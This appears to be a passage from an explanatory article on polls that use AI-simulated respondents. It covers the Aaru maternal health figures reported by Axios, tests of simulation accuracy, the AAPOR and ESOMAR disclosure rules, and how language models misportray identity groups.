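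The same day, the news site Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026) covered the campaign and reported Aaru's finding that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses, at first without explaining what Aaru does. The figures were 52.6% for physicians and 52.1% for nurses, so an error of three points could remove both majorities. They were also for trust in physicians and nurses as messengers on maternal health, which isn't quite the same as trusting your own doctor. Axios later added that Aaru is "an AI simulation research firm", but the story still says Aaru's findings "show" what people think.

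Twelve days after the first story, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026) attributed the 88% figure to the think tank without mentioning Aaru or simulation. Anyone who read only this story would assume the figure came from a survey of Americans.

The 88% may still be about right. In July the same campaign commissioned a survey of 1,001 registered voters, which Axios' *Poll* (2026) reported with its dates and a three-point margin of error. In it, 77% said maternal health in America needs to improve, and 86% said so after hearing some facts about it. The survey asked a different question, so it can't confirm or refute the 88%. But the interviews took only five days, so human data on the subject was obtainable.

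### Sample sizes and trends

Heartland Forward had published Aaru's simulations before. It said its 2024 poll on attitudes to AI had at least 500 respondents per state and results "free from human bias". Talk Business & Politics' *Heartland Forward poll finds broad support for AI* reported the same number of respondents "among residents aged 15 and older". In the Nebraska Examiner, Gross began with what "a vast majority of Americans" feel about AI, and only then explained that Aaru generates its respondents from news and social media.

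For the 2025 edition, Heartland Forward announced that the poll had "surveyed 2,000 respondents" in 20 states. That number suggests a precision that a simulation doesn't have. When the survey company Verasight increased its own simulated sample from 500 to 5,000, the error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, according to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*

Heartland Forward also reported that 71% of simulated respondents in 2025 wanted employers to offer training in AI, up from 56% in a simulation ten months earlier. If pollsters had interviewed people both times, a 15-point rise would suggest that many had changed their minds. Between two simulations, the rise could also come from a new model, a different prompt or newer background data.

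### What the firms say

Aaru doesn't seem to have replied publicly to the criticism of the Axios story. It defended its method in 2024, after predicting that Kamala Harris would win the US presidential election. Mendoza (2024) reported in *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* that the company got most of its predictions wrong but said AI was still better than traditional polling.

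Other companies also emphasise accuracy. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) quotes Joseph Wright, co-founder of the simulation start-up Semilattice, who complains that the word "synthetic" makes people think of fakes. He expects simulations to earn trust as weather forecasts did, by being right repeatedly.

That can work for elections, because officials count the votes. Recht sees nothing wrong with using a model to predict an election, since the result is a definite number that will soon exist. But no later event will reveal how many Americans considered maternal mortality a serious problem in March 2026. Recht and Leif Weatherby went further in a *New York Times* essay on the Axios case, calling simulated opinions "pure fictions" (summarised in Tangermann, *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*). That seems too harsh when a method has a good record on similar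 questions, but its results are still only forecasts.

A simulation's accuracy on elections would also be weak evidence of its accuracy on maternal health. In Verasight's tests, a simulation came within about two points of real polls on Donald Trump's approval and the congressional vote, which pollsters ask about constantly. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by up to 12.8 points.

Even elections are hard to predict with simulated voters when the result isn't in the training data. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* used GPT-6 Sol to simulate voters in 14 states, with forecasts finalized five weeks before the vote. The root mean squared error in the winning margin was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. The simulation correctly predicted nine winners and the polls ten. Verasight sells surveys of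 real people, so it has an interest in this result, and 14 races is a small test. But it published its method, and it couldn't have adjusted the forecasts to fit the outcome.

### When estimates feed on each other

FiftyPlusOne, which averages American polls, responded to the Axios case by refusing all polls with simulated respondents. Its *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) also cites a second such poll from the same period, by the Public Sentiment Institute. FiftyPlusOne objects partly because simulations are likely to share errors, sometimes by drawing on the polls themselves.

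The ban also covers polls that mix simulated and human respondents. This is stricter than necessary if the pollster has corrected the model's error with a random sample of people, but an aggregator usually sees only the published results and can't check whether the pollster did so.

FiftyPlusOne also warns of a feedback loop in which simulations learn from earlier simulated polls. The second Axios story shows how this could begin. An AI developer could not tell from its sentence about "88% of Americans" that the figure was model output, and so would not know to remove it from training data. There is no evidence that later models have learned this figure, but it would be hard to detect if they had.

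### Rules for pollsters and market researchers

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended its ethics code in June 2026, three months after the Axios story. Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), respondents are human beings, and researchers shouldn't use "poll" or "survey" for data created through AI. When they release results, they must state:

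- whether the sample is random, non-random, AI-generated or a combination, making it clear if some participants weren't human
- how they generated any AI responses
- how many human responses they collected
- what tasks AI performed, and at which steps researchers validated its output
- the limitations of the design, including those of the AI tools.

For the maternal health study, the number of human responses would apparently be zero. Under AAPOR's code, researchers must also correct factual misrepresentations of their data by clients and sponsors, so a firm can't excuse an error by blaming the press release. The code doesn't prohibit simulation. AAPOR expects everyone in the field to follow it, but companies that don't belong to the association have less reason to.

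The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) and ESOMAR, the professional association for market researchers, have an international code for the field. Daily Research News' *ESOMAR Code Gets Major Overhaul* (2025) reported its latest revision in June 2025. According to ICC (2025), the code is mandatory for ESOMAR members and applies to clients as well as researchers. Article 7 requires researchers to disclose the role of AI and the extent of human oversight, and Article 9 requires them to tell the public if they used synthetic data, according to Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026*.

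The UK Statistics Authority's official guidance, *Ethical considerations relating to the creation and use of synthetic data* (2022), appeared a month before ChatGPT and covers artificial datasets of all kinds. In the chapter on transparency, the Authority asks producers to explain the benefits and limitations of synthetic data in terms suited to each audience, because many people, including some statisticians, may not know what synthetic data are.

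Disclosure helps only if somebody insists on it. In August 2026 a company calling itself Median Strategies released poll results for three American elections that were invented rather than simulated, and AAPOR (2026) condemned them as fabrication. A candidate's campaign and some news outlets repeated the numbers. But PBS News' *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* explains that the *New York Times* and FiftyPlusOne kept them out of their databases, noting that basic information was missing, such as who ran the firm.

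### Harm to the people described

Simulated surveys can also harm the groups they are meant to represent. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people in the United States across 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered as members of a group, while others described or imitated a group they didn't belong to. The models, including GPT-4, answered each question 100 times as a member of each group.

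The researchers used six measures to test whether each of four models gave answers closer to those of a group's members or to those of outsiders. The question about what it is like to be a member of the group in America gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Two political questions gave 48 comparisons for each identity, and the answers were significantly closer to outsiders' in 15 for White people, 27 for people with impaired vision and 32 for non-binary people. For example, when GPT-4 discussed immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

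Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because people rarely state their identity when they write online, while text that names a group often comes from outsiders. They connect the problem to a long history of others speaking for disabled people. For instance, carers and relatives of autistic people have pushed for medical treatment, while many autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma.

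The models' answers also varied less than people's on every question and nearly every measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five answer categories across 100 responses. As GPT-4's output was made more random, it became nonsense before it became as varied as the human answers.

The study tested models from 2023 and found no clear misportrayal on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive. Wang and colleagues argue that newer models will have the same problems as long as training rewards the most likely text. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* provides some support for this. It compared 193 people with five open models on stereotypes about 50 groups and again found systematic differences.

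In Heartland Forward's simulation, 51.1% of simulated Black respondents were extremely concerned about maternal mortality, compared with 28.8% of simulated White respondents. This gap is doubtful. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found that synthetic surveys were especially error-prone for Black adults and Republicans. Differences between groups also tended to be too large in Pew's simulations and too small in Verasight's, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than the simulated one.

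Human surveys miss many of these people too. Online panels can't reach the 37% of the world's population who, according to Wang and colleagues, have never used the internet. But those people also wrote little of the text that models learn from, and Shor and colleagues found that models do worse on less common groups. When a survey leaves a group out, the data is at least visibly missing, and someone may later pay to collect it, whereas a simulated figure makes it look as if the data already exists.

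Demographic extrapolation carries a similar risk. If a model underestimates how well adults in Ethiopia who left school early would do on a test, and an evaluator publishes the estimate as their success rate, readers will take it as a fact about how little these people can do, even though nobody gave them the test.

### "Above 99% of humanity"

Suppose an AI developer announces that its new system outperforms 99% of humanity on reasoning. AAPOR's requirements for surveys apply quite well to this claim, although no survey code was written for it.

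| AAPOR asks researchers to state | The developer should state |
|---|---|
| The population under study | Whether "humanity" includes young children, people who can't read and people with cognitive decline |
| The number of human responses | How many people took the test, who they were, how they were recruited and which populations nobody tested |
| How AI generated the responses | The estimating model and its version, the full prompt, the date and any link to the system under test |
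| How researchers validated the output | The error for groups with known results, the error of the unchanged rate for the same groups, and whether the model could have memorised the answers |
| The limitations | The estimates from every model and prompt tried, not only those behind the headline |

The last row matters because a few decisions about how to set up a simulation can dramatically change how well it matches human data. Tangermann attributes this finding to the psychologist Jamie Cummins. Suppose five models estimate that 0.3%, 1%, 2%, 6% and 14% of the world's population would do at least as well as the system. A developer who reports only the 1% estimate can claim that the system outperforms 99% of people. Across all five estimates, that figure ranges from 86% to 99.7%, and the true value may lie outside that range.

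An honest version takes two sentences: "The system scored higher than 97% of 4,000 adults tested online in the US and UK. Five language models estimate that it would outscore between 86% and 99.7% of the world's population, but nobody has tested this." Because the observation and the prediction are in separate sentences, a journalist who quotes only the first will still be right.

Romero and colleagues already disclose much of the information listed in the table, but they call a question's level "empirical difficulty" even when it comes from a model's estimate of the world's success rate. "Estimated difficulty" would be harder to mistake for a measurement.

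### Where a wrong simulation does little damage

Simulated respondents are safest when people will check the result before anyone relies on it. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, an AAPOR task force report (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), identifies three uses for them in surveys, according to Dominic Ricottone's wiki: testing a questionnaire before it goes out, filling in missing answers afterwards, and producing synthetic data. Testing is a good way to find broken skip patterns, which send people to the wrong question, and it hardly matters for this whether the simulated opinions are realistic. Filling in missing answers is riskier, because the model's guesses become part of the results.

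Wang and colleagues also accept simulation in some cases where a human study would cost too much or expose participants to distressing material. They are most reluctant to use it for questions about what it is like to belong to a group.

Key points out that a company that trusts a bad simulation may launch a dud product, and a campaign may lose an election, but each has mostly hurt itself. When a government makes the same mistake, it hurts people it never consulted. Jon Nash, whose company Prime Radiant is building simulated voters to help canvassers in a British mayoral election, told Key that there is very little interest in using synthetic data in policy because it lacks credibility. But Key cites a report in *The Spectator* that Morgan McSweeney, then chief of staff in Downing Street, was experimenting with synthetic voters. A ministry that used them to decide which group most needed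 a service could easily choose the wrong one, as happened in at least half of the cases in Chen and colleagues' simulations.

AI evaluators can also use simulated test-takers for low-risk tasks, such as spotting ambiguous questions, discarding items that look far too easy, or deciding which populations to recruit first. If the simulation is wrong, they will waste some time and money, but they will find the errors when people take the test.
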